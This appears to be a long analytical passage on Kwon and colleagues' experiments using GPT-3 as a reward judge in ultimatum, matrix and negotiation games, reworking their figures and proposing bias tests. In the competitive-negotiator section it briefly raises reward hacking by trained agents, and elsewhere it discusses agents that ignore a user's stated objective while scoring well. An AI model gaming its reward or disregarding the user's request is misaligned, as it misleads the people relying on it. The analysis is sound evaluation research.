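The choice of offers matters just as much once the agent is deployed, because human Proposers don't spread their offers evenly. In the experiments that Fehr and Schmidt tabulate, 71 percent of offers were between 40 and 50 percent of the pot, and virtually none were above half. In one of those experiments, by Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler, 75 percent of offers were even splits. The 60 percent user wants to reject all the even splits, but a judge with a 50 percent cut-off would approve of accepting them, so its labelling accuracy on that set of offers would be about 25 percent.

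If the user checked only earnings, she might not notice the wrong cut-off, because the agent that ignored her rule would look better than one that followed it. In that experiment, an agent that followed her rule would reject nearly every offer and earn almost nothing, while the agent with the wrong cut-off would take half the pot three times out of four.

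## Matrix games: welfare, equality, Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality

In the ultimatum game, the judge had to infer a user's threshold from examples. For the matrix games, Kwon and colleagues used zero-shot prompting, which supplies no examples. The user only names a well-known idea of a good outcome, such as equality, and GPT-3 has to recall what the idea means and find the outcomes that fit it. All four ideas are respectable, and in three of the four games the outcome that two cooperative people would choose satisfies every one of them. This makes it hard to tell whether the judge followed the request or simply favoured cooperation.

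### Four objectives and four games

An outcome maximizes total welfare if it has the greatest sum of payoffs, and it satisfies equality if both players receive the same payoff. Rawlsian fairness is named after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that inequalities should benefit the least advantaged most. An outcome meets this objective if the worse-off player gets as much as possible. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no other outcome gives one player more without giving the other less.

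In Chicken, 2–2 is the outcome when both drivers swerve and 0–0 is the crash.

| Outcome | Sum | Equal? | Lower payoff | Pareto-optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–2 | 4 | yes | 2 | yes |
| 1–3 | 4 | no | 1 | yes |
| 3–1 | 4 | no | 1 | yes |
| 0–0 | 0 | yes | 0 | no |

Three outcomes tie for the greatest total welfare. The same three are Pareto-optimal, because in moving from 3–1 to 2–2, for example, player 1 would lose a point. Both 2–2 and the crash satisfy equality. Rawlsian fairness is the only one of the four criteria that selects 2–2 alone.

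Kwon and colleagues also used the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt and the Battle of the Sexes. Their paper lists payoffs only for Chicken, so the payoffs below for the other three games are common textbook values.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player can cooperate or defect. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) gives the usual condition on the payoffs, T > R > P > S. T is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, yet both earn more when they both cooperate (3 each) than when they both defect (1 each).

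In the Stag Hunt, two hunters who go after a stag together get 4 each. A hunter who goes after a hare gets 3 whatever the other does, and one who hunts the stag alone gets 0. In the Battle of the Sexes, a couple want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. If they go to the same event, the one who prefers it gets 2 and the other gets 1. If they go to different events, both get 0.

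The table lists the outcomes that satisfy each objective.

| | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2–2, 1–3, 3–1 | 2–2, 0–0 | 2–2 | 2–2, 1–3, 3–1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3–3 | 3–3, 1–1 | 3–3 | 3–3, 5–0, 0–5 |
| Stag Hunt | 4–4 | 4–4, 3–3 | 4–4 | 4–4 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2–1, 1–2 | 0–0 (both ways of missing each other) | 2–1, 1–2 | 2–1, 1–2 |

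### The question and how the answers scored

The prompt labels the four outcomes as options A to D, leaves out the game's name and tells GPT-3 to think step by step before it finishes the definition. Kwon and colleagues found that the multiple-choice layout improved the answers. They tried prompts on the Battle of the Sexes until one gave accurate results, and used the same structure for every game. GPT-3's answers varied in form, so the researchers converted them to rewards by hand.

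An answer scores 0 if it includes any wrong outcome. The paper doesn't specify the score for a correct but incomplete answer, such as naming only 2–2 for equality in Chicken, but we can work it out from the scores given for random guessing.

Suppose a guesser tosses a coin for each of the four options to decide whether to name it, and k of the options are right. The guesser avoids all the wrong options with probability 1/2^(4−k), and in that case names half of the right ones on average. If an answer earns the fraction of right options that it names, the expected score is

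½ · 1/2^(4−k) = 2^k / 32.

This is 0.0625 when one option is right, 0.125 when two are and 0.25 when three are. Averaging over the four games in the table gives 0.125 for total welfare, 0.125 for equality, 0.078 for Rawlsian fairness and 0.172 for Pareto-optimality, which match the paper's four figures. This shows that naming one of two right outcomes scores one half, since the figure for equality would have been 0.188 if incomplete answers had earned full marks and 0.063 if they had earned nothing.

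The match is also good evidence that the other three games had payoffs like the textbook ones. If the Prisoner's Dilemma had a very large T, for example, one-sided defection would maximize total welfare, and the figure for welfare would no longer fit.

### What the judge and the agents got right

GPT-3's labelling accuracy averaged 0.61 when the prompt stated the objective and 0.19 when it didn't, compared with 0.125 for random guessing. Stating the objective improved accuracy by 48 percentage points when the payoffs were in their usual places and by 36 when Kwon and colleagues scrambled them. These gains average 42 points, which matches the difference between 0.61 and 0.19, so those two figures seem to be averages across both versions.

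The objective may not account for all of the gain. As printed, the prompt without an objective also lacks the instruction to think step by step and a definition for GPT-3 to complete, and either of these could have helped GPT-3 read the payoffs correctly.

The agents trained with the judge's answers scored 100 percent on total welfare and equality, and 75 percent on Rawlsian fairness and Pareto-optimality. Their average, 88 percent, is far above the judge's, partly because the labels were scored more strictly and partly because the agents' results cover only the regular order.

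GPT-3 completed three of the definitions correctly. For Rawlsian fairness, it wrote about "the minimum reward that the player could get" if the other player maximises their own reward. This confuses two ideas that are both called "maximin". Rawls's version compares the two players' rewards in each outcome and favours the outcome where the worse-off player gets the most. In the game theory version, a player protects herself by choosing the action whose worst possible reward is highest.

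The safety reading and the Rawlsian outcome agree in Chicken. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so two cautious drivers both swerve and get 2–2. They disagree in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where defecting guarantees 1 and cooperating guarantees nothing, so two cautious players end up at 1–1 although the Rawlsian outcome is 3–3. In the Stag Hunt, two cautious players would both hunt hares and miss the 4–4 outcome. A judge that always applied the safety reading would have misled the agents in at least those two games, and they would have reached 50 percent at most. They reached 75 percent, so GPT-3 probably didn't consistently apply its own definition.

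Worked examples may convey an objective to a language model better than its name does. In *Strategic Reasoning with Language Models*, Gandhi, Sadigh and Goodman (2023) asked code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model, to act as a broker in DealOrNoDeal and propose a fair deal, given both players' values. After five worked examples, its proposals were on average 1.20 points short of the best possible deal on the Rawlsian measure and 0.96 short on equality. Random deals were about 4 points short on both.

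GPT-3 defined Pareto-optimality correctly, but the agents still failed to achieve it a quarter of the time. Kwon and colleagues attribute this to inconsistent reasoning about whether a particular outcome fits the definition. Current models rarely make mistakes on sums and comparisons this small, so these errors are weak evidence of how a judge would perform in 2026. The choice of games and objectives, however, would cause the same difficulty with any judge.

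### An agent that ignores the request

An agent could ignore the user and always pick the mutually good outcome: 2–2 in Chicken, 3–3 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 4–4 in the Stag Hunt and one of the shared evenings in the Battle of the Sexes. With textbook payoffs, it would satisfy 15 of the 16 pairs of game and objective. The agents trained with GPT-3's rewards satisfied the equivalent of 14.

| Agent | Total welfare | Equality | Rawlsian fairness | Pareto-optimality | Average |
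|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with GPT-3's answers | 100% | 100% | 75% | 75% | 88% |
| Always picks the mutually good outcome | 100% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 94% |
| Picks an outcome at random | 44% | 50% | 31% | 56% | 45% |

Labelling accuracy has the same weakness. A judge that named only the mutually good outcome, regardless of the objective, would score 0.63 under the paper's rule, slightly more than GPT-3's 0.61. If it named both outcomes in the Battle of the Sexes where the players spend the evening together, it would score 0.72. Neither average can therefore show that the judge took the objective into account.

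The separate objectives are more informative, because an agent that misses Rawlsian fairness or Pareto-optimality can't have picked the mutually good outcome, which satisfies both in every game. The trained agents' misses on these two objectives lowered their scores, but they were therefore moves away from conventional play. Failing at Pareto-optimality means choosing an outcome when another would have helped one player without hurting the other, and hardly anyone would call that sensible.

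If the judge had favoured cooperation over the requested objective, agent accuracy could have dropped in only one of the 16 pairs of game and objective, equality in the Battle of the Sexes. The couple get equal payoffs only if they spend the evening apart, so an agent asked for equality has to choose that outcome. A judge that favoured cooperation would instead train its agent to choose a shared evening, which is wrong under this objective. Since the trained agents were perfect on equality across all four games, they must have chosen 0–0 here, so the judge's rewards matched the request rather than the convention of cooperating.

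But Kwon and colleagues also tuned the prompt on the Battle of the Sexes. If an early wording had led GPT-3 to approve of the shared evenings under equality, they would have seen that the answer was wrong and had reason to change the wording. The result shows that some prompt gets GPT-3 to reward equal failure, but not how often an untuned prompt would.

A real user also probably would not want this. A couple who asked for a fair arrangement would probably toss a coin between the two events, which gives each of them 1.5 on average. The experiment excludes that solution because the agent must choose a single outcome. A judge that started to favour a shared evening would then break the ground-truth rule but might still please the couple.

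The answers GPT-3 (text-davinci-002) gave to the no-objective prompt don't suggest that it favours cooperation by default either, though the invented payoffs make them weak evidence. If it did, agents trained on those answers should have scored close to 94 percent. They averaged 54 percent, much nearer to the 45 percent of random picks. Later models often cooperate when they play such games themselves, so a newer judge might well favour cooperation by default.

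### Slides that the agents' scores would hide

The judge could also have mislabelled some outcomes without lowering the agents' scores. Under equality, a judge that leans towards convention might leave out the crash in Chicken, 1–1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma and the pair of hare hunters in the Stag Hunt. Under Pareto-optimality, it might reject 5–0 in the Prisoner's Dilemma because one player exploits the other completely, even though that outcome meets the definition. Each omission would lower the judge's labelling score, but the agent would still score full marks by choosing an outcome the judge accepted.

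The judge's average is consistent with many omissions of this kind. An answer that named only the mutually good outcome under equality would score one half in Chicken, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt. One could check the saved answers to see whether GPT-3 left out the outcomes that people dislike more often than the ones they like. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, one could compare how often it left out 1–1 and 3–3 when the user asked for equality. A careless judge should leave out both about equally often. The prompt was not tuned on this game, so the comparison would be cleaner than the one in the Battle of the Sexes.

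Such an omission would not harm most users, since few people who ask for equality want a crash. It would matter to a user who did want one, because the agent would have no incentive to pick that outcome.

### Scrambled payoffs

Kwon and colleagues scrambled the payoffs to check whether the order of the options influenced GPT-3. In the regular version of Chicken, both players take action 1 in option A and the payoff is 2–2. In the scrambled version, option A has the same actions but pays 3–1, and the 2–2 payoff moves to option B. All four objectives depend only on the payoffs, so the correct payoff pairs stay the same but have different letters.

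Labelling accuracy fell for most objectives in the scrambled order. The researchers suspect that GPT-3's training data included the standard games, in which each pair of actions usually goes with particular payoffs. Assuming the no-objective prompt scored about 0.19 in both versions, accuracy was about 0.67 in the regular order and 0.55 in the scrambled one.

A judge that relied entirely on memory would have done much worse. In regular Chicken, always answering A scores an average of 0.54 over the four objectives, because A's 2–2 outcome satisfies all of them. In the scrambled version, A is 3–1, which is neither equal nor Rawlsian, and always answering A scores 0.17. GPT-3's smaller drop suggests that most of its accuracy came from the numbers in the prompt, with some help from familiarity.

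Scrambling can't detect a preference for cooperation, however, because a judge that looked for the most cooperative payoffs would find 2–2 under any letter. Detecting that preference requires changing what the user asks for.

### Asking for the opposite

A user could do this by asking for the largest gap between the players' payoffs, the lowest total payoff, or the lowest payoff for player 2.

| | Mutually good outcome | Largest gap | Lowest total | Lowest payoff for player 2 |
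|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chicken | 2–2 | 3–1, 1–3 | 0–0 | 0–0 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3–3 | 5–0, 0–5 | 1–1 | 5–0 |
| Stag Hunt | 4–4 | 3–0, 0–3 | 3–0, 0–3 | 3–0 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 2–1 or 1–2 | 2–1, 1–2 | 0–0 | 0–0 |

The agent that always picks the mutually good outcome now satisfies only one of the twelve game-objective pairs, or 8 percent. It succeeds when the objective is the largest payoff gap in the Battle of the Sexes, because the outcomes where the players spend the evening together are also the ones with unequal payoffs. Random choices would satisfy 40 percent of the pairs, and an obedient agent would satisfy all twelve. On the original objectives, the cooperative and obedient agents were only 6 percentage points apart.

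The lowest total is especially useful to compare with total welfare because both require the judge to add the same four pairs of numbers, and they differ only in whether it then picks the lowest or the highest sum. If a judge found the highest total reliably but the lowest much less often, poor addition could not explain the difference.

Gandhi and colleagues ran a similar test, with the language model as a player instead of a judge. They used 35 games, made from seven types with five sets of payoffs each, and gave code-davinci-002 both players' goals. One goal was "daxity", a made-up word they defined as a player's own payoff minus the opponent's.

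| Goal of the model and its opponent | Objective stated, no examples | With worked reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|
| Both maximise total welfare | 22 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Both maximise daxity | 8 of 35 | 33 of 35 |
| Each maximises own payoff | 10 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Model helps an opponent who maximises own payoff | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

The last row counts against the explanation that the model was pulled towards cooperation. Helping the opponent is the most generous of the four goals, so such a pull should have improved this score, but the model almost always got it wrong. Choosing at random between the two actions would have been right about half the time, so the error was systematic. The first two rows do fit the explanation, since the model managed the friendly goal far more often than the competitive one.

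The worked examples fixed nearly all of the errors. They worked through the possible outcomes and their values in two simple games where players maximised their own payoffs, and a sentence then described the new goal. Without the steps for searching through outcomes, the daxity score fell from 33 to 21. These results suggest that poor reasoning was the main cause of the failures. Once the model could do the calculation, it chose outcomes that put it ahead of its opponent almost as reliably as outcomes that served the common good.

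The word "daxity" may have made this easier, because it has no bad associations. A user is more likely to ask for an agent that is "ruthless" or "spiteful", and writers often use those words to express disapproval. An experiment could give a judge the same rule under a neutral name and a loaded one. The calculation would be identical, so any difference in the verdicts would come from the word.

There is some evidence of a slide when models have to adopt a competitive attitude themselves. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models*, assigned models one of four attitudes: altruistic, prosocial, individualistic or competitive. A competitive person wants the largest difference between her own payoff and the other's. Each model then answered six questions, choosing among nine ways of dividing coins between itself and a fictional person.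 The researchers summarised its choices as an angle,

θ = arctan((A_o − 50) / (A_s − 50)),

where A_s is the average number of coins the model kept and A_o the average it gave away. If both averages are above 50 by the same amount, the angle is 45 degrees. If the model keeps more than 50 and leaves the other person with fewer than 50, the angle is negative, as one would expect of a competitive person.

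Zhang and colleagues found that the models tended towards neutral values over pronounced ones. This apparent slide may have started before any coins were exchanged, because each model first wrote a description of a person with the assigned attitude and then set a goal to match. A mild description of a competitive person would lead to mild choices, even if the model followed it exactly.

Dividing coins with a fictional person is not a strategic game, because the other side makes no decisions. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) applies the same scale of attitudes to the Centipede Game, a social dilemma in which players take turns. In October 2026, it still described this kind of conditioning as new for language models in strategic interactions. The models in that experiment are again players.

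Training agents on hostile goals is also feasible. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024), in *Dynamics of Moral Behavior in Heterogeneous Populations of Learning Agents*, put pro-social and anti-social learners together in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and studied how they changed one another's play. Testing a judge on a hostile goal would take less work than any of these experiments. The matrix-game prompt already includes the four outcomes and a question about which ones fit, so an experimenter would only have to replace "greatest total welfare" with "lowest total welfare" and see whether the judge selects the crash.

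## Stubborn, pushover, competitive and versatile negotiators

In the ultimatum and matrix games, the judge assessed a single decision or a table of payoffs, whereas a negotiation is a sequence of offers. Kwon and colleagues trained Alice to divide books, hats and balls with Bob as a stubborn, versatile or competitive negotiator, or as a pushover. Three of these styles depart from what most people consider fair or sensible. A pushover gives away points she could have kept, and stubborn and competitive negotiators turn down reasonable compromises. GPT-3 had very little trouble judging these styles, although a judge with a strong preference for fair dealing should have struggled. This was partly because the experimenters defined the styles so simply that ideas about fairness hardly affected the judgments.

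### What the judge reads

The moves "propose" and "insist" each state how many books, hats and balls the player wants to keep. "Agree" accepts the other player's last offer. After "end", each player makes a final selection of items. This version of the game comes from *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* (2021), by Kwon, Karamcheti and colleagues, who used coded moves because agents that bargain in free text can end up producing degenerate dialogue.

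With codes, a program can compare two lines to check whether Alice repeated an offer. But the codes also remove all tone, so Alice can't plead, flatter, apologise or threaten to leave, and the judge has only the quantities to assess.

Each transcript lists both players' values, their moves and their final points. The prompt contains three example transcripts, each with a Yes or No answer and a short explanation. Kwon and colleagues trained an Alice agent with ordinary points as the reward, took the examples from its negotiations with Bob, and made sure that the three answers were not all the same.

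### Four rules, two questions

The ground-truth rules are short:

- **Stubborn:** Alice repeatedly suggests the same proposal.
- **Versatile:** Alice does not suggest the same proposal more than once.
- **Pushover:** Alice gets fewer points than Bob.
- **Competitive:** Alice gets more points than Bob.

Kwon and colleagues write that they gave the judge examples of each style but no definitions. In the stubborn prompt, however, the explanation for the Yes is that Alice "repeatedly suggested the same proposal", and the explanation for both Noes is that she did not. These explanations state the rule for stubbornness, so the judge only had to apply a rule already in the prompt, as with the "$3" in the ultimatum prompt.

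The four rules depend on whether Alice makes the same proposal twice and on which player scores more. Two identical proposals are enough for a Yes in the stubborn prompt, so every negotiation is either stubborn or versatile, but not both. Pushover and competitive are opposites except when the players tie. A tie satisfies neither rule, and every failed negotiation is a tie at 0–0.

### Four negotiations over the same items

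The paper includes one negotiation by each of the four trained agents. Each negotiation is over the book, the hat and the three balls from the earlier example. Alice values the hat at 7, each ball at 1 and the book at 0. Bob values the hat at 7, the book at 3 and the balls at 0.

The versatile Alice opens by asking for the book and the hat, which are worth 0 + 7 = 7 points to her. Bob asks for the hat. Alice then asks for the book and two balls, worth 0 + 2 × 1 = 2 points to her, and Bob agrees. He gets the hat and the remaining ball, worth 7 + 0 = 7 points to him. Alice satisfies the versatile rule because she made two different proposals, but she also satisfies the pushover rule because she finished five points behind Bob.

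The same arithmetic for all four negotiations gives this table.

| Agent trained to be | Value to Alice of each of her proposals | Final points (Alice–Bob) | Rules satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 7, 2 | 2–7 | versatile, pushover |
| Pushover | 3, then accepts Bob's offer | 3–10 | versatile, pushover |
| Competitive | 3, 10 | 10–3 | versatile, competitive |
| Stubborn | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8, 7 | 0–0 | stubborn |

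The negotiations by the versatile agent and the pushover satisfy the same rules, so no one could tell from the rules alone which agent was which. The pushover's deal is also better for both players. The versatile Alice kept a book that was worthless to her and worth 3 to Bob, and she left him a ball that only she valued. She earned her reward for changing her proposal, whether or not the change made sense.

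The pushover and the competitive Alice both open by asking for the book and all the balls, and Bob replies by asking for the book and the hat. The pushover accepts, and she loses no points compared with her opening offer because she had already given up the hat. The competitive Alice instead insists on the hat and the balls, which raises her demand from 3 points to 10, and Bob gives in.

The stubborn Alice asks for the hat and one ball five times, while Bob asks for the hat five times. She then asks for only the hat. This is no concession to Bob, who doesn't value balls, and he refuses. Bob is as stubborn as Alice under the same rule.

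Their failure did not reduce Alice's reward in training, because the judge gives a stubborn negotiation a reward of 1 whether it ends in ten points or none. If the working mother used an agent trained this way for her salary negotiation, it would be stubborn, as she wanted, but would have no incentive to secure a salary.

### The rules and the ordinary words

The rule counts even a hard bargainer as a pushover if she ends up with less than the other side, although the word usually means someone who gives way easily.

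The stubborn prompt includes such a case. Alice values one book at 3, four hats at 1 each and one ball at 3, while Bob values the book at 10 and nothing else. Alice asks first for the book and the hats (7 points), then for the book and the ball (6), and finally for the hats and the ball (7). Bob asks only for the book and accepts the last proposal, so Alice gets 7 points and Bob gets 10.

Alice got everything except the book, the only item Bob cared about. She can't get more than 7 in any deal that gives him the book. The final deal has the highest total available, and most people would call it a success for both players. Under the rule, however, Alice is a pushover, and with these items she could be competitive only by leaving Bob with 0.

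A different problem with versatility is that a negotiator can count as versatile while insisting on the same item. With the book, the hat and the three balls, Alice can make eight different proposals that include the hat, because she can ask for it with or without the book and with zero to three balls. All eight are worth at least 7 points to her. She could demand the hat eight times in a row without repeating a proposal and count as versatile throughout, though anyone watching would call her stubborn.

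Under the rules, Alice also counts as versatile if she accepts Bob's first offer, because she has made no proposal that she could repeat. This happens in the episode that the stubborn prompt presents for judgement, where Bob asks for three balls, Alice agrees at once and she loses 1–9. Alice counts as stubborn if she repeats her opening offer once, even if she then surrenders completely.

More recent work on negotiating language models describes styles in terms closer to ordinary usage. *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) includes a persona prompt that tells an "unyielding" seller to refuse almost every offer and hold out for the maximum. Repeating an offer once would not be enough to fit that description.

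*TERMS-Bench* (2026) sorts negotiating agents into four types by how their price offers change, and finds that the types also differ in how they speak. Its "accepters" stay warm and accommodating while gradually moving toward the other side's price, which is close to what people mean by a pushover. One of its "refusers", GPT-4o-mini as a seller, opened at 90, although the buyer could pay at most 51.6 and the seller could accept as little as 30.9. It rejected the buyer's first counter-offer and ended the negotiation. Most people would call that stubborn, but the seller named its price only once, so it would pass Kwon and colleagues' rule for versatile negotiators.

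### How accurate the rewards were

Averaged over the four styles, the judge's labels and the agents it trained were far more accurate than those of the supervised model.

| Source of the reward | Labelling accuracy | Agent accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as judge | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Supervised model, same three examples | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Ground-truth rule | – | 0.84 |

Kwon and colleagues argue that the supervised model had the easier problem because it received structured data instead of text. This seems wrong for the two rules about points. The model's inputs were the items and their values, the coded moves and the final split, but apparently not the points. It would have had to learn from three examples to multiply each player's items by their values, add up the results and compare the totals, whereas the judge could read both totals at the end of the transcript.

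The average scores fit this explanation. The supervised model averaged 0.50 overall, with 0.58 on the stubborn style and, as explained below, about 0.70 on the versatile style. Its scores on pushover and competitive must therefore have averaged about 0.36, which is worse than chance. Much of the judge's advantage may therefore come from having the points printed for it.

The judge scored 0.97 on the stubborn style, and Kwon and colleagues describe its labels for the competitive style as near-perfect too. On the versatile style, it did about as well as the supervised model. If it scored roughly 0.70 there, the overall average of 0.90 implies about 0.95 for pushover. These last two scores are estimates, because the paper plots the scores for each style without printing them, but they suggest that most of the judge's mistakes were on the versatile style.

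Because accuracy under the rules does not show how the agents played, Kwon and colleagues also report Alice's average lead over Bob, the share of her moves in a negotiation that were unique, and the share of negotiations that ended in a deal.

| Style | Alice's lead, in points | Unique moves | Deals reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Versatile | 0.17 | 99% | 98% |
| Pushover | −2.95 | 82% | 100% |
| Competitive | 2.92 | 74% | 88% |
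| Stubborn | 1.36 | 52% | 82% |

### Losing and winning on request

The pushover result is the clearest evidence in this experiment that a reward followed the requested style. Alice always reached a deal and lost by about three points on average. Losing is neither fair nor in her interest, so she would not have learned to do it from a judge that rewarded fairness or self-interest instead of the requested style.

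The free-text negotiations that Lewis and colleagues ran in 2017 give a rough idea of how Alice would have played under an ordinary reward. An agent that only imitated people scored 5.4 against 5.5 for a copy of itself. After training on points, it scored 7.1 against 4.2 for the imitator. Those agents wrote in English, so their scores are not strictly comparable with Alice's, but they suggest that an ordinary reward would take her from about level with Bob to about three points ahead. The pushover reward moved her about three points in the opposite direction.

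The reward also explains why the pushover always reached a deal. The agent gets a reward of 1 for a deal in which it is behind and 0 for a failed negotiation, so accepting a bad offer immediately is the safest way to get the reward.

The competitive agents are harder to interpret. Their lead of 2.92 points is evidence against a shift toward fairness, which would have brought Alice's score closer to Bob's. But Lewis and colleagues' agent learned to lead by almost the same margin, 2.9 points, when it was rewarded only for points. A judge that ignored the word "competitive" and rewarded Alice for doing well could therefore have trained a very similar agent.

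The two aims conflict in some negotiations. In the case where Bob valued only the book, a self-interested Alice would take the 7–10 deal, but a competitive Alice would rather keep the book and stay ahead, even if she ended up with 3 points and Bob with none. Comparing Alice's own scores under a competitive reward and an ordinary one would help to distinguish the two aims, but the table gives only the difference between her score and Bob's.

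About 12 percent of the competitive agents' negotiations ended without a deal. The resulting 0–0 tie doesn't satisfy the rule, so their accuracy could not have been higher than about 88 percent. When there was a deal, Alice's average lead was about 3.3 points (2.92 / 0.88).

Agents trained on the exact competitive rule failed to reach a deal even more often, which lowered their accuracy. The rule encourages this failure. Suppose Bob offers a split that would leave Alice one point behind. She earns a reward of 0 whether she accepts or walks away. If demanding more gives her even a 10 percent chance of getting ahead, her expected reward is 0.1, so she should hold out. A reward based on her points would have given her some reward for accepting the split.

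A perfect judge would create the same incentive, so this does not explain why the agents trained by GPT-3 reached more deals than those trained on the exact rule. Kwon and colleagues suggest reward hacking or chance variation in training, and chance is plausible with only three training runs per condition. The judge may also have occasionally approved a deal that Alice narrowly lost, which would make agreement more attractive than failure. Such mistakes would push her slightly toward conventional play, but they could still raise her accuracy under the competitive rule by saving deals that she might go on to win. Since the judge's labels for this style were nearly perfect, any such effect would have to come from very few mistakes.

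### Varying and repeating proposals

The supervised model roughly matched the judge's labelling accuracy on the versatile style by almost always answering No. Out of 100 negotiations, about 30 were versatile, and the model rewarded about four.

The model was right 74 times out of 100 if all four of those rewards went to versatile negotiations, and 66 times if all four went to negotiations with repeated proposals. The first model would slowly teach Alice to vary her proposals and the second would teach her to repeat them, even though their accuracies differ by only eight points. Even in the better case, the model would miss 26 of the 30 negotiations that deserved a reward.

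The agents trained with the judge's rewards learned the versatile style almost completely, with 99 percent of their moves unique, so the judge's mistakes must have followed a different pattern. In a negotiation where Alice makes four moves, a single repetition lowers the share of unique moves to 75 percent at most. If four moves is typical, only about 4 percent of the negotiations can have contained a repetition. The versatile agents would then have followed their rule about 96 percent of the time, and the other three styles must have averaged about 75 percent to bring the overall figure down to 80. The versatile style would therefore be among those the agents learned best, even though the judge labelled it least accurately.

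Agents trained on points alone tend to repeat the same demands, and the versatile reward removed this habit. Kwon and colleagues found in 2021 that such agents "badger their partner with the same unfair proposals". Lewis and colleagues saw the same habit in free text, where their agents often rephrased one demand turn after turn.

However, the result cannot show whether the judge was rewarding the requested style or conventional good negotiating. Most people think a negotiator should try something else after a refusal. The versatile agents also finished almost level with Bob and nearly always reached a deal, as one would expect if the judge ignored the request and rewarded reasonable compromise. Distinguishing the two explanations would require the judge's verdicts on negotiations where Alice keeps changing her proposal but concedes nothing, such as the eight demands for the hat.

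Agents trained on points already tended to repeat their moves, so a stubborn agent is weaker evidence that the reward changed anything. The competitive agents are a useful comparison because their reward did not depend on repetition. Their moves were 74 percent unique, against 52 percent for the stubborn agents, so the stubborn reward probably did increase repetition beyond what trying to win would produce.

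The stubborn agents' results also varied the most, with an average lead of 1.36 and a spread of ±2.24, compared with ±0.64 for the pushover and competitive agents. This is unsurprising because the reward ignores points. The stubborn agents failed to reach a deal in 18 percent of negotiations, more than any other style. A judge that preferred compromise would have tended to reduce these failures, but the actual judge's labelling accuracy of 0.97 leaves little room for such a preference.

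### Where a preference for fairness could enter

The ultimatum prompt asked whether an outcome was desirable, while the negotiation prompt asks about Alice's behaviour, specifically whether she is a stubborn negotiator. Someone who dislikes stubborn people can still recognise one, and the same may be true of a language model. If the judge prefers fairness, that preference is therefore less likely to affect the reward under this wording. The simplicity of the rules should reduce its influence further.

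A preference could still affect how the judge interprets the word. For example, the judge might call Alice stubborn more readily when she wins by a lot, because "stubborn" is often a criticism. The examples in the prompt would support this reading, since the one labelled Yes is a 9–0 win for Alice and the two labelled No ended 9–4 and 7–10. Without the explanations, a judge could reasonably conclude that stubbornness means leaving the other player with nothing.

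A harder test would use negotiations where the repeated proposal is fair. Suppose Alice proposes an even split five times and Bob keeps asking for more. She is stubborn under the rule, but a judge influenced by fairness might answer No because her offer was reasonable. The experimenter could then change only the players' values, so that the same five proposals would give Alice nearly everything. Alice would still be stubborn under the rule, so if the judge's answer changes from No to Yes, the fairness of the offer must have influenced it.

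The rule for the pushover style requires a Yes for both the 3–10 deal, where Alice accepted Bob's first offer, and the 7–10 deal, where she held out for everything except the book. A judge that answered Yes to the first and No to the second would lose labelling accuracy, but many users who asked for a pushover would agree with it. In a small pilot study, Kwon and colleagues let users label their own examples without seeing these rules, so such an answer would not automatically count as a mistake.

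## How wording, examples and the choice of judge change the reward

The judge's labelling accuracy of 0.97 on the stubborn style came from a single prompt written by Kwon and colleagues. An ordinary user might choose another word for the style, pick other negotiations as examples or explain them badly. The researchers therefore changed one part of the prompt at a time, trying three versions of each part, and measured accuracy again.

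| What changed | The three versions | Average labelling accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original prompt) | – | 0.97 |
| The word "stubborn" | headstrong, obstinate, froward | 0.91 |
| The example negotiations | mixed answers, all Yes, all No | 0.93 |
| The explanations | good, poor, none | 0.79 |
| Supervised model, for comparison | – | 0.58 |

Changing the explanations lowered accuracy the most, and the average of 0.79 probably understates the effect because one of the three versions had good explanations. If that version matched the original prompt's 0.97, the other two averaged (3 × 0.79 − 0.97) / 2 = 0.70, which means ten times as many mistakes as with the original prompt.

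### Why the explanations matter most

An explanation specifies which meaning of the style word the judge should use. In the original prompt, three things set the stubborn example apart from the other two: Alice repeated a proposal, Bob finished with no points, and Bob cut his own demand from the hat and two balls to the hat alone. A user could mean any of these by "stubborn". The trained stubborn agent's failed negotiation fits only the first two, because Alice repeated herself and Bob got nothing, but Bob never lowered his demand. Results in the ultimatum game also depended on the explanation, with a loss of about 32 points when the single example had none.

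This also explains why the synonyms made the results only slightly worse. "Froward" is a rarely used old word for contrary, but the judge didn't need to know it because the explanations still gave the rule. A made-up word might have worked nearly as well. The synonym test therefore shows that the choice of word hardly matters when the prompt states the rule, but not how the judge would interpret the word alone. Testing that would require using the synonyms without the explanations.

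A slide is also most likely without the explanations, since a judge with no rule to apply has to rely on its own idea of a stubborn person. Kwon and colleagues report how often the judge was wrong but not which negotiations it got wrong, so the 0.79 could reflect a preference for fairness or confusion. The test with a fair proposal repeated five times would reveal more if the explanations were removed.

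Later judges also depend on written criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compared ways of prompting GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-70B to score answers, and found that the models needed both a reference answer and a description of what each score means to match people's ratings. Step-by-step reasoning added little once the criteria were detailed. Averaging several sampled scores also worked better than taking the model's single most probable answer, which was the method Kwon and colleagues used. Averaging would give Alice a graded reward, which Kwon and colleagues had hoped to add by using the probabilities of the judge's words.

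The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites evidence that representative examples in the prompt make a judge agree more with human raters, while excessive complexity makes it agree less. It also cites a finding that safety judges remain sensitive to how a criterion is phrased.

### Three explained examples or hundreds of labels

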